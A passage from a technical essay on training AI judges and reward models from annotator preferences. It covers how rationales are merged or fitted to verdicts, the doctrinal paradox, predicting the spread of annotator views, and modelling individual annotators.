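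For the creative-writing test, the researchers collected 350 pairs with three annotators each and removed the 143 (41%) on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Taste probably mattered most in the pairs they removed.

#### Merging reviews into one voice

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Lai and colleagues give three annotators' reviews to Gemini 3 Pro and have it write the reference as a single "omniscient judge". The model must follow the majority verdict and not mention the reviewers. If the reviewers disagree, it should favor those who found an objective error over those who expressed a preference.

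On the necklace pair, this would produce a case for Response 2. The case would probably rest on Cem's complaint, since an omission looks more like an objective error than excessive length does. Ben also voted for Response 2, but his reason might appear as a minor point or not at all. A reader could not tell that two of the three annotators thought Response 1 covered the material.

#### Writing reasons for a known verdict

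Most of R-Align's training data has labels but no comments. For these examples, Gemini 3 Pro receives the label and has to explain why the winning response is superior. The prompt states that the model's task is not to decide the winner. If the responses don't differ in any important way, the model should explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label.

A label chosen carelessly therefore gets as polished a justification as one chosen with care. The instruction about minor factors could even produce a reference that praises a bulleted list, and the judge would then have to match the kind of rationale R-Align is supposed to penalise.

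Label-conditioned rationales, which are written to fit a known verdict, can still be useful for training. In *RationalRewards*, a study of AI-generated images, Haozhe Wang and colleagues reveal the label because even Gemini 3 Pro disagrees with people on about 30% of image pairs. A judge trained on the same amount of data from the same large model, but without this procedure, was 6.8 points less accurate on one benchmark of generated images and 17.3 points less accurate on one of edited images. Unlike Lai and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also discard rationales that don't lead back to the label, but a rationale that passes may still give reasons no annotator had.

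Another approach is to adopt one voter's rationale whole. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, have a committee of language models vote on whether a document supports an answer, then take the rationale of the member with the greatest weight on the winning side. The rationale fits the verdict because the same member produced both. For the necklace pair, this method would choose Ben's or Cem's rationale, whichever voter had more weight.

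### When the majority's reasons support the losing response

Letting annotators vote on each reason as well as on the verdict may seem fairer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem agree that Response 1 is better if and only if it covers what the asker needs and is a suitable length.

| | Covers what the asker needs? | Suitable length? | Response 1 better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
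| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent with one another, even though each annotator's answers are consistent. A rationale built from the majority's answers would be that Response 1 covers what the asker needs and is a suitable length, so Response 2 is better.

Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. In an example from *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge accepts both, another only the contract, and the third only the breach. Two of the three judges therefore find a contract and two find a breach, but two also find the defendant not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the problem the discursive dilemma because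 it can affect any group that reasons from shared premises.

They also describe a version in which the group is unanimous. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would support this only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the device, although each premise is accepted by two of them.

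The same could happen if three annotators all rejected Response 1, one for its length, one for its omissions and one for its tone. The other two would dismiss each annotator's complaint. HelpSteer3-Preference's filter, which keeps only annotators who agree on the winner, would not remove such a pair.

Real annotators seldom share an exact rule, and they may weigh length and coverage differently. The majority's views on these qualities would then not strictly imply any verdict, so they would not formally contradict the majority verdict. But a rationale that combines the most popular view of each quality could still read like an argument for the response most annotators rejected.

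#### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that other voting procedures have the same problem. They assume at least two people, who judge at least two basic propositions, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). No procedure can always produce group judgments with those same properties if it also meets three conditions:

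- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on individuals' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group that wants a coherent set of judgments has to give up at least one requirement.

| Way out | What the group gives up | Result for the necklace pair |
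|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons and derive the verdict | Systematicity | Response 1 wins, against two of the three annotators |
| Vote on the verdict and fit the reasons to it | Systematicity | Response 2 wins, but the rationale overrules the majority on length or coverage |
| Take no position on some reasons | Completeness | Response 2 wins without a stated reason |
| Adopt one person's judgments | Anonymity | Ben's or Cem's rationale becomes the reference |
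| Exclude some combinations of views | Universal domain | The pair leaves the dataset |

Voting on the reasons would sometimes contradict the recorded label, so it is of little use to a developer who wants to explain that label. The methods above use the other four options. Lai and colleagues fit reasons to the verdict, Binghai Wang and colleagues ignore conflicting points, Mishra and colleagues adopt one member's rationale, and the dataset filters exclude pairs.

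*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proved that excluding the right combinations would be enough to avoid the paradox. Majority voting gives consistent results if people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Ann, Ben and Cem can't form such a line. Each is alone on one proposition (Cem on coverage, Ben on length and Ann on the verdict), so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Annotators could line up if all their disagreements came from one difference, such as how much detail they like. A filter based only on verdicts can't detect whether they line up.

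#### Preferences and judgments

Kornhauser and Sager think some groups can safely ignore the paradox. They distinguish preferences, on which each person has the final say, from judgments, which have to meet an outside standard. In their example, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants the rib restaurant, each because she thinks the food is better there. Jane thinks the rib restaurant has better food but wants the bistro because it is close. Most of them choose by food quality, and most think the rib restaurant has better food, but two of the three want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager say the friends should simply go to the bistro.

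If annotators report which response they would rather receive, they are like the friends. The correct explanation of the majority verdict is then that more people chose Response 2, and that counting votes treats everyone equally and satisfies the most people. A text arguing that Response 2 is better on its merits would not explain that verdict. But if annotators apply a guideline, they are more like the judges in the contract case, and contradictory reasons are a defect in the group's decision.

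### Recording dissent beside the verdict

A court has to rule for one side, but its judges don't have to agree on one rationale. In the US Supreme Court, a majority opinion gives the result and the reasons that most of the justices agree on. If most agree on the result but no set of reasons has majority support, the opinion with the most support on the winning side is a plurality opinion. Other justices on that side can write concurring opinions, and justices who disagree with the result can write dissents. On the necklace pair, the ruling would be 2 to 1 for Response 2, with separate opinions from Ben and Cem, a dissent from Ann and no majority opinion.

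Later courts still have to know what rule such a ruling sets. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the narrowest grounds on the winning side count as the holding. This works when one position contains the other. If one annotator objected to every answer of more than 100 words and another only to those of more than 300, the second objection would be narrower. Neither Ben's reason nor Cem's contains the other, so neither is narrower. A judge model in training faces much the same problem as a later court, because it has to infer from past verdicts how to decide new pairs.

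In an earlier article, *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) suggest that judges who face the paradox should hold a "metavote" on whether to decide by issues or by outcome. The judges would first discuss matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent. Annotators who work separately can't do this, so the developer makes the choice for them, often in a line of a prompt.

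Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, want AI systems to record the views they decide against, as courts do. R-Align's instruction to speak in one voice and never mention the reviewers does the opposite. Xu et al. also mention work in which a language model mediates by drafting a joint statement from what group members have written.

A rationale for the necklace pair that records a dissent might be that Response 2 is better because Response 1 is far too long for the question, although some readers would find the longer answer useful. Under Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward, adding the dissent at the end of the judge's list would not change the score, because unmatched reasons lower it only when they come before matched ones. To reward the dissent, a developer would need references that include dissents, but the pairs with a winner in HelpSteer3-Preference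 have no dissenting votes left.

### How much the measured gains support

The best defence of a single reference is that many of its points concern errors anyone can check. In another of Binghai Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks which season of the television series *Continuum* has a particular plot. Annotators objected that one response invented plot details. If they are right, the objection holds whatever the reader's taste. The reference also loses very little by leaving out a comment such as "the response is perfectly helpful".

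The gains in accuracy mostly come from tests of this kind. JudgeBench asks judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. According to Zhilin Wang and colleagues, RM-Bench creates its worse chat responses by putting errors into good ones, sometimes by changing a single word. In its hard cases the wrong response is also longer or more heavily formatted, so a judge that prefers long answers will do badly. Both benchmarks grade code only on whether it is correct. When Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on their code pairs, for which annotators also considered comments and style, it scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions. They suggest this difference in standards may explain the low score.

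Higher scores on these benchmarks are therefore good evidence that scoring rationales makes judges check facts more carefully, but they are little evidence of its effect on pairs like the necklace one, where neither response contains an obvious error.

The tests of trained chat models come closer to matters of taste. The 7-point gain in creative writing is the most relevant result, but a language model scores that test. Binghai Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to requirements in the prompts, such as word limits and required elements, which can also be checked. With R-Align's larger judge, the chat model scored 92.6 on WildBench, a set of real user requests, compared with 88.1 under outcome-only training. Language models also score the WildBench answers.

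Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, and that strict matching could penalise a valid one. They consider this mostly a theoretical problem, because the strongest models rarely fail the check. For example, GPT-5 with reasoning had an S-Corr of 11.7% on HelpSteer3-Preference. They conclude that for good preference data the underlying logic is "sufficiently objective".

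Binghai Wang and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. Their best models recovered only about 40% of the annotators' points, and they take this as a sign that language models can't yet replace human annotators. The two results are compatible, because a judge can name the deciding factor and still miss most of the other points. But agreement on the deciding factor is weaker evidence when a language model has chosen that factor. Gemini 3 Pro wrote R-Align's references and also graded how well rationales matched them, and its S-Corr was by far the lowest, between 1.6% and 5.6%.

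Other strong models also matched the references more often when Gemini had written them from the label alone. GPT-5's S-Corr was 6.9% on PPE-Preference, which had no human comments to merge, although GPT-5 predicted human verdicts less well there than on HelpSteer3-Preference (64.7% against 76.0%). Part of the agreement between models and references may therefore reflect how language models tend to explain a choice. Human judgments closely matched the meta-judge's, but the check covered only 53 rationales and tested whether they matched the reference, not whether the reference was the only good one.

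Neither team trained a judge on references that kept the annotators' conflicting reasons. Their experiments compare a merged reference with no reference at all, so they can't separate the benefit of scoring reasons from the effect of removing disagreement first.

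## A rationale that explains the distribution of views

A developer can keep annotator disagreement in the training data and train the judge to predict what share of annotators chose each verdict and to write a rationale that accounts for those shares. Researchers have worked mostly on predicting the shares and much less on the rationales.

### Training on the label distribution

Developers usually train towards the label distribution with log loss. If a share p of the annotators chose Response 1 and the judge predicts a share q, the loss is

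L = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q equals p. For the necklace pair, p is 1/3, so a judge that predicts 1/3 has a loss of 0.64 and one that predicts 0.01 has a loss of 1.54. The confident judge has a slightly lower loss on Ben's and Cem's votes, 0.01 each instead of 0.41, but a higher loss on Ann's, 4.61 instead of 1.10.

Three votes establish little about how views are distributed. If one annotator in three prefers Response 1, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from about 0.06 to 0.79. With 33 votes out of 100, it still runs from 0.25 to 0.43. Small samples can also hide disagreement. If exactly a third of people preferred Response 1, three randomly chosen annotators would be unanimous a third of the time.

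This matters less for training than for any single pair, because a judge learns from thousands of pairs and some of the accidents cancel out. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the distribution of human ratings, but measures the mismatch against the least favourable distribution within a set distance of the observed one. This reduces the benefit of fitting the exact votes that a few people happened to cast.

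### Reward models that learn a spread

A Bradley-Terry reward model can also predict one third, by giving Response 2 a reward 0.69 higher than Response 1's. But a single reward for each response can't distinguish between everyone finding the responses about equally good and two groups having strong, opposite preferences, since both can produce a probability near one half.

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that can. For each response it predicts a mean reward μ and a variance σ², where the variance represents how much annotators differ about that response. The difference between the two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

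r_1 − r_2 ~ N(μ_1 − μ_2, σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2)

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to rate similar responses similarly. During training, Zhang and colleagues set it from the share of annotators who declared a tie. They count a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the resulting probabilities close to the annotators' votes.

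Suppose the mean difference is −1, in favour of Response 2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators prefer Response 2, 16% declare a tie and almost nobody prefers Response 1. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 60% prefer Response 2, 17% declare a tie and 23% prefer Response 1. A model with only one reward per response would give the same difference in both cases.

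Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly diverged. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
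|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The classifier in the last row predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5 and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. It works only for HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each response separately.

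The standard models did slightly worse than guessing. Learning a spread helped, and it didn't reduce the mean-and-variance model's accuracy. An AUROC of 0.648 still means ranking the wrong pair as more divisive about 35% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for telling a reader that people disagree about a particular pair.

### AI judges on divided pairs

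Zhang and colleagues also tested an AI judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, 73.1% of high-agreement pairs, and 76.0% of pairs with strong preferences in both directions. The results were less clear on HelpSteer2, where it named a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs, 64.6% of high-agreement pairs, and 65.0% of the most strongly diverging pairs.

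The judge also tended to take the same side when annotators were divided. Given a response that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous prompts, an AI judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification.

These habits affect published evaluations. Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests would lose marks on each one, even though people disagree about whether a model should comply.

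Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie where preferences are likely to diverge. A tie avoids taking sides, but it misdescribes the necklace pair, since none of the three annotators thought the responses were equally good. Giving the share of annotators who held each view describes the disagreement better.

### Getting shares from a judge

#### Asking for a probability

The simplest approach is to have the judge write a probability. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges, called autoraters in the paper, to do this after an optional passage of reasoning.

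Their method needs only one vote per pair. The vote y is 1 if the annotator preferred the response in question and 0 otherwise, and a judge that states probability q receives the Brier reward:

R = 1 − (q − y)²

If a share p of annotators would prefer that response, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The judge can affect only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. On the necklace pair, a judge that gives 1/3 for Response 1 would average 0.78, and one that gives 0 would average 0.67. Under ordinary outcome-only training, however, the judge gets the highest average reward by always naming the majority's choice.

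Li and colleagues compared two ways of spending 50,000 annotations. They trained one judge by imitation on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and another with the Brier reward on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. With the small model Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.097 for the imitation judge and 0.076 for the Brier judge, compared with 0.107 for an untrained judge that reasoned before answering. Adding more pairs helped more than measuring each pair's split more precisely. The Brier judge also gave the same verdict in 89% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, compared with 81% for the untrained judge.

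The annotators in this experiment were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a randomly chosen persona. The only test on human labels used the majority vote of three experts, which the Gemma judge matched 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn a distribution from single votes, but it doesn't show that the judge learned how people's preferences are distributed.

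The reward also scores a vote share instead of a verdict but, like outcome-only training, ignores the rationale the judge writes first. In one version, however, Li and colleagues trained the judge on rationales written for a distribution. They showed Gemini the vote share and had it write reasoning to fit. Adding this reasoning slightly increased the error for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.097 to 0.103, and reduced it for another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.114 to 0.103.

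#### Reading the judge's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a developer can read the probabilities of the verdicts "A" and "B" instead of taking only the likelier one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that these probabilities contain useful information even when the verdict changes with the order of the responses. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner gave 73.1%.

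Written reasoning tends to destroy information about the distribution of views, because it pushes nearly all the probability onto one option. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses, its probabilities were always closest to the labels if it wrote no reasoning first. This is awkward for generative reward models, which have to write a rationale before the verdict.

The probabilities can also be badly overconfident. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined judges that compared passages by their relevance to a search query. In about three quarters of the cases where swapping the passages' order reversed the judge's preference, the judge was more than 95% confident both times.

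Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant that best fits a set of labels, usually majority labels. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested this on image and language tasks with labels from many people. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, constants fitted to majority labels predicted the human distribution worse than constants fitted to the distribution itself. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of annotators chose it, so it carries no information about which items call for less confidence.

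#### Steering the judge's internal state

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, correct the judge partway through its computation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. Their method changes this list at one layer and leaves the model's own parameters alone:

h′ = h + αVa(x)

Here h is the hidden state for item x, and V holds a small number of directions in which the method can shift h. A linear function takes h and the judge's initial scores for each rating and outputs a(x), the amount to move in each direction. The constant α scales the whole correction. The remaining layers turn h′ into new probabilities for the ratings. Training on individual human votes adjusts only V and the linear function.

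Lyu and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and human distributions with Jensen-Shannon distance. Their version is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Across 14 benchmarks, steering reduced the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that adjusts only the final probabilities reached 0.377. Fine-tuning did slightly better than steering, at 0.338, but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

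On the two benchmarks that come from datasets discussed here, the distance fell from 0.542 to 0.432 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and from 0.641 to 0.546 for HelpSteer3's code preferences. The HelpSteer3 result was the worst of the 14. Part of the remaining distance is probably sampling noise. If a judge correctly predicted that a third of people prefer Response 1, but all three annotators happened to choose Response 2, the prediction's distance from their votes would be 0.36.

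The corrected judge is more useful for estimating averages than for describing single pairs. On both preference datasets, Lyu and colleagues combined its predictions with human ratings for 10% of the items. The resulting estimates were as precise as if they had collected 38% to 39% more human ratings. But the method outputs only probabilities, so it doesn't explain why people disagree.

### Whether reasoning helps predict disagreement

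Considering both sides before answering might help a judge predict how annotators split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 setups. The study compared ordinary chat models that answered directly, the same models prompted to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), and DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason at length through training on problems with one checkable answer. The models came in five sizes. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included examples, and whether the model stated the predicted split itself or they inferred it from ten sampled answers.

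The data covered hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2 preferences. On the items that divided annotators most, the DeepSeek-R1 models predicted the share of annotators giving each answer better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons. Ordinary models did better with chain-of-thought than without it in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the DeepSeek-R1 models to reason for longer made little difference. Asking a model for the shares directly nearly always worked better than estimating them from sampled answers.

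On the divisive HelpSteer2 pairs, with no examples in the prompt, the average error in the predicted share was 0.272 for ordinary models that answered directly, 0.202 for ordinary models that used chain-of-thought, and 0.240 for the DeepSeek-R1 models. All three results are worse than those of a judge that always answered "half and half", which would never be wrong by more than 0.167 because Ni and colleagues selected pairs on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes.

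A small model fine-tuned on human votes had an error of only 0.094 on the same pairs. But on randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, its predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.003). It may have learned to predict a fairly even split everywhere. The best prompted model reached a correlation of 0.23.

Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning for 40 hate speech and emotion items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the other model's reasoning discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages the first approach. This is the study's most direct evidence about rationales, because it shows that a text can be careful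 and relevant to the guideline while leaving out why people disagree.

#### Newer models

These models date from early 2025 or before. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, most of them newer, on natural language inference items with 100 annotators each. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the model's probabilities were closer to the human distribution after reasoning than before it. This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with other models rather than comparing the same model before and after reasoning.

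Chen and colleagues then inserted one model's reasoning into another to see whether the text or the model reading it mattered more. On one of the three datasets, the text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy. But it accounted for only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the model reading it accounted for 83%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern less strongly. Most of the text's influence on accuracy came from the very end, where the conclusion usually appears.

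If judges behave the same way, a rationale largely determines which response wins but has little influence on how much probability the other response receives. A judge could describe Ann's view fairly in its rationale, conclude that Response 2 is better, and then predict that hardly anyone prefers Response 1. However, Chen and colleagues read the shares from the probabilities of the answer words. A judge that has to write the share as its conclusion, such as "about a third", might give a number that matches its rationale more closely.

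Other tests of newer models give mixed results. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, collected 40 answers from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The spread of the models' answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human labels, at 0.23 and 0.20. A much smaller, older model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.47.

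*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Two of the researchers and an AI judge each evaluated 300 comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other 55% of the time on the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of the time where it was most confident. The judge's probabilities implied almost the same rates, 52% and 82%. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models also chose "hard to say" more often on questions where three annotators agreed less.

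*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models agreed with a human annotator about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. This drop does not by itself show that the models had information about which texts were ambiguous. When people are divided, no single answer can match them all, so agreement would fall even without that information.

Newer models' confidence therefore seems to carry some information about where people disagree. But none of these studies repeats Ni and colleagues' test on HelpSteer2 with the strongest current models, so it is unclear how well those models would predict a split among annotators over two chat responses.

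### Using explanations to estimate the split

Annotators' explanations might help because they show what people can disagree about. In an earlier study, Beiduo Chen and others (2024) gave language models a few experts' labels and explanations and had them estimate how many people would choose each inference label. Xu and Jurgens report that smaller models trained on these estimates gave inconsistent results.

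A judge could also generate several lines of reasoning and keep the best. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Learning with Disagreements, a competition to predict annotators' labels on four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The team had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B predict each item's label distribution ten times. A second model rated each reasoning step as great, okay or bad, and the team kept the prediction with the best average rating.

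| Method | Error on sarcasm | Error on inference |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten predictions | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Prediction with the best-marked reasoning | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| Closest of the ten to the human labels | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The last row requires knowing the answer, but it shows that a much better prediction was usually among the ten. Marking the reasoning did not identify it, although the same approach works in mathematics. Averaging the predictions, which ignores the reasoning, worked better.

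One likely explanation is that sound reasoning about disagreement is compatible with many different shares of annotators holding each view. "Some readers will find 356 words too long" is true whether 10% or 60% do. A developer who scores each step of a rationale for a split may therefore reward sensible remarks without making the predicted shares more accurate.

### What the rationale would contain

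A rationale for the necklace split has to connect the shares with reasons. It might be:

> Readers who want a quick answer will probably prefer Response 2, because Response 1 is 356 words long. Those who want help thinking the choice through will prefer Response 1, unless they find it leaves out what they need. About a third of annotators are likely to choose Response 1.

The rationale attaches each reason to the kind of reader who would hold it, so it can include both Ben's complaint and Cem's without contradicting itself. A developer could also learn from it that a shorter response with the same content would win over some of the people who rejected Response 1.

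*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* points out that a rationale written after a verdict reflects only that verdict, even if the judge gave the alternative a probability of 40%. A developer could instead have the judge write one rationale for each possible verdict. For the necklace pair, Ann's side would get its own rationale, but a single rationale would have to cover both Ben and Cem, who disagree about what is wrong with Response 1. The judge could also write a persuasive case for a verdict that nobody holds, so each rationale would need to appear with the share of support for its verdict.

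There is little evidence that such texts describe real annotators. Xu and Jurgens note that some models that predict individual annotators' labels also produce explanations, usually by showing which parts of the input mattered, but that researchers rarely check these explanations against how the annotators behaved.

### A split has causes, but does it have reasons?

Ben and Cem each have a reason for preferring Response 2, but the two-to-one split in favor of it is a fact about the group. Explaining the split means finding out what the members want and how many want it. Support, one of the five senses of "correct" set out earlier, therefore works differently here. "Response 1 is far too long" supports a verdict for Response 2, but it doesn't show that a third of people would disagree.

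A judge can still have reasons to *predict* a split. If most people who ask short questions want short answers, the judge should expect Response 2 to win by a wide margin. But this is evidence about people, and the judge could accept it without thinking either response is better. A rationale for the distribution is therefore more like an explanation of a forecast than an evaluation of the responses.

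This also changes what a probability means. When a judge outputs one third for Response 1, the number might be a prediction that a third of people prefer it, or it might reflect uncertainty about which response is better on a question with one right answer. For "Does silver tarnish?", that uncertainty could be reasonable if the judge lacked the relevant information, but a rationale about readers' different needs would make no sense. Ni and colleagues make a related point about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If 60% of annotators choose a label and the model predicts it with full confidence, the model has correctly predicted the majority label but given no probability to the labels the other 40% chose.

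Different explanations can predict the same split perfectly. Suppose there are only three types of annotator, who judge the necklace pair as Ann, Ben and Cem do. Someone then shortens Response 1 to 60 words without losing any content. Annotators like Ben switch to it, and the others keep their verdicts.

| Make-up of the group | Share for Response 1 | Share after shortening |
|---|---|---|
| One third like Ann, two thirds like Ben | 1/3 | 1 |
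| One third each like Ann, Ben and Cem | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One third like Ann, two thirds like Cem | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The correct rationale differs from row to row, but log loss and the Brier reward are the same in every row. A judge could therefore attribute the whole split to length without scoring any worse, even if length bothered nobody. Votes on the original pair can't correct this mistake, but votes on the shortened pair could, as could the annotators' stated reasons to the extent that they are reliable.

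The shares are still useful despite this objection. If a judge were trained on enough varied pairs, including some where the longer response isn't the more complete one, it could learn how many people care about length and how many care about completeness. But its rationale for any one pair would still be a hypothesis about the group, and an accurate predicted share is only weak evidence for it.

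### Whose views the distribution describes

The share of annotators who hold a view can depend on which group is asked. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's expert annotators with its crowdworkers. The experts gave different labels from each other on 50.1% of pairs, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups chose different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and opposite winners on 9.2%. In the human judgments collected for MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

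When the crowdworker and expert pools choose opposite winners, the combined labels split evenly, although neither pool is divided. If the dataset's designers had hired three crowdworkers and one expert, the same opinions would probably have split three to one. A rationale that began "readers are evenly divided" would therefore partly describe how many annotators were hired from each pool.

But the 9.2% doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because some of the reversals probably come from having only two people in each pool. Suppose everyone came from one population in which 80% preferred one response in each pair and 20% preferred the other. Two randomly chosen people would sometimes both be in the minority, so the two pools would have opposite winners in about 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

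Jha's test of AI judges is better evidence of a difference between the pools. Three open-weight models all agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the pools differed only by chance, there would be no reason for all three to agree more with the same pool. Jha first suspected that noisier expert labels caused the gap, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judge had the smallest gap. The models' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha had no information about their training data.

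Differences between the expert and crowdworker pools largely averaged out in overall rankings. Both pools' labels put MultiPref's six chat models in the same order. Jha estimates that at least one model would change rank 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten, because more models would be nearly tied. A rationale concerns one pair at a time, so the differences don't average out there.

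A developer who wants a rationale for the distribution therefore has to choose the population before collecting votes. For a medical assistant, doctors' views on whether an answer is accurate may matter more than patients', while patients may be better judges of whether they can understand it. Combining both groups into one set of shares would hide that they were judging different things. The rationale could instead report each group separately if the dataset records who cast each vote. Jha found that two of the four preference datasets examined could not support the comparison, because one had only one participant per conversation and the released version of HelpSteer2 contained combined scores without annotators' identities.

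## A rationale from one annotator's viewpoint

A developer can also tell the judge whose view to take. The judge receives something that identifies a person, such as an annotator number, a set of past verdicts or a description of their tastes, and writes the rationale that this person would give. For the two annotators who chose Response 2 in the necklace pair, the rationales might be:

> For Ben: Response 2 is better. Response 1 covers what the asker needs, but I would not read 356 words to choose a necklace, and Response 2 makes its point in 53.

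> For Cem, Response 2 is better. I don't mind Response 1's length, but it goes through many factors and still leaves out what the asker needs. Response 2 at least says what the choice depends on.

The two texts contradict each other, which is acceptable here because each has to match only one annotator. A judge that wrote Cem's text when asked for Ben's would be wrong, even though the verdict is the same. The voting paradoxes also don't arise, because the judge doesn't have to combine different annotators' views.

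The last sentence of Cem's text is harder to judge. Cem's original complaint was only about Response 1, and the sentence fills that gap, but it attributes to Cem something Cem never said. A rationale that matches one annotator's view can also repeat a bad reason. If an annotator preferred an answer because it said that silver never tarnishes, the correct rationale from that annotator's viewpoint would include this false claim.

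### One output per annotator

Researchers first modelled individual annotators' labels, but not the reasons for them. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model with one output for each annotator. They pointed out that majority votes can label one sentence as hate speech and a very similar one as harmless, which adds noise to the training data and hides how consistent the annotators were.

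*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted labels count by allocating seats on a jury to annotators with chosen characteristics. The system fills the seats by drawing matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label the item, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages. On the necklace pair, a jury with two seats for people like Ann and one for people like Ben would choose Response 1.

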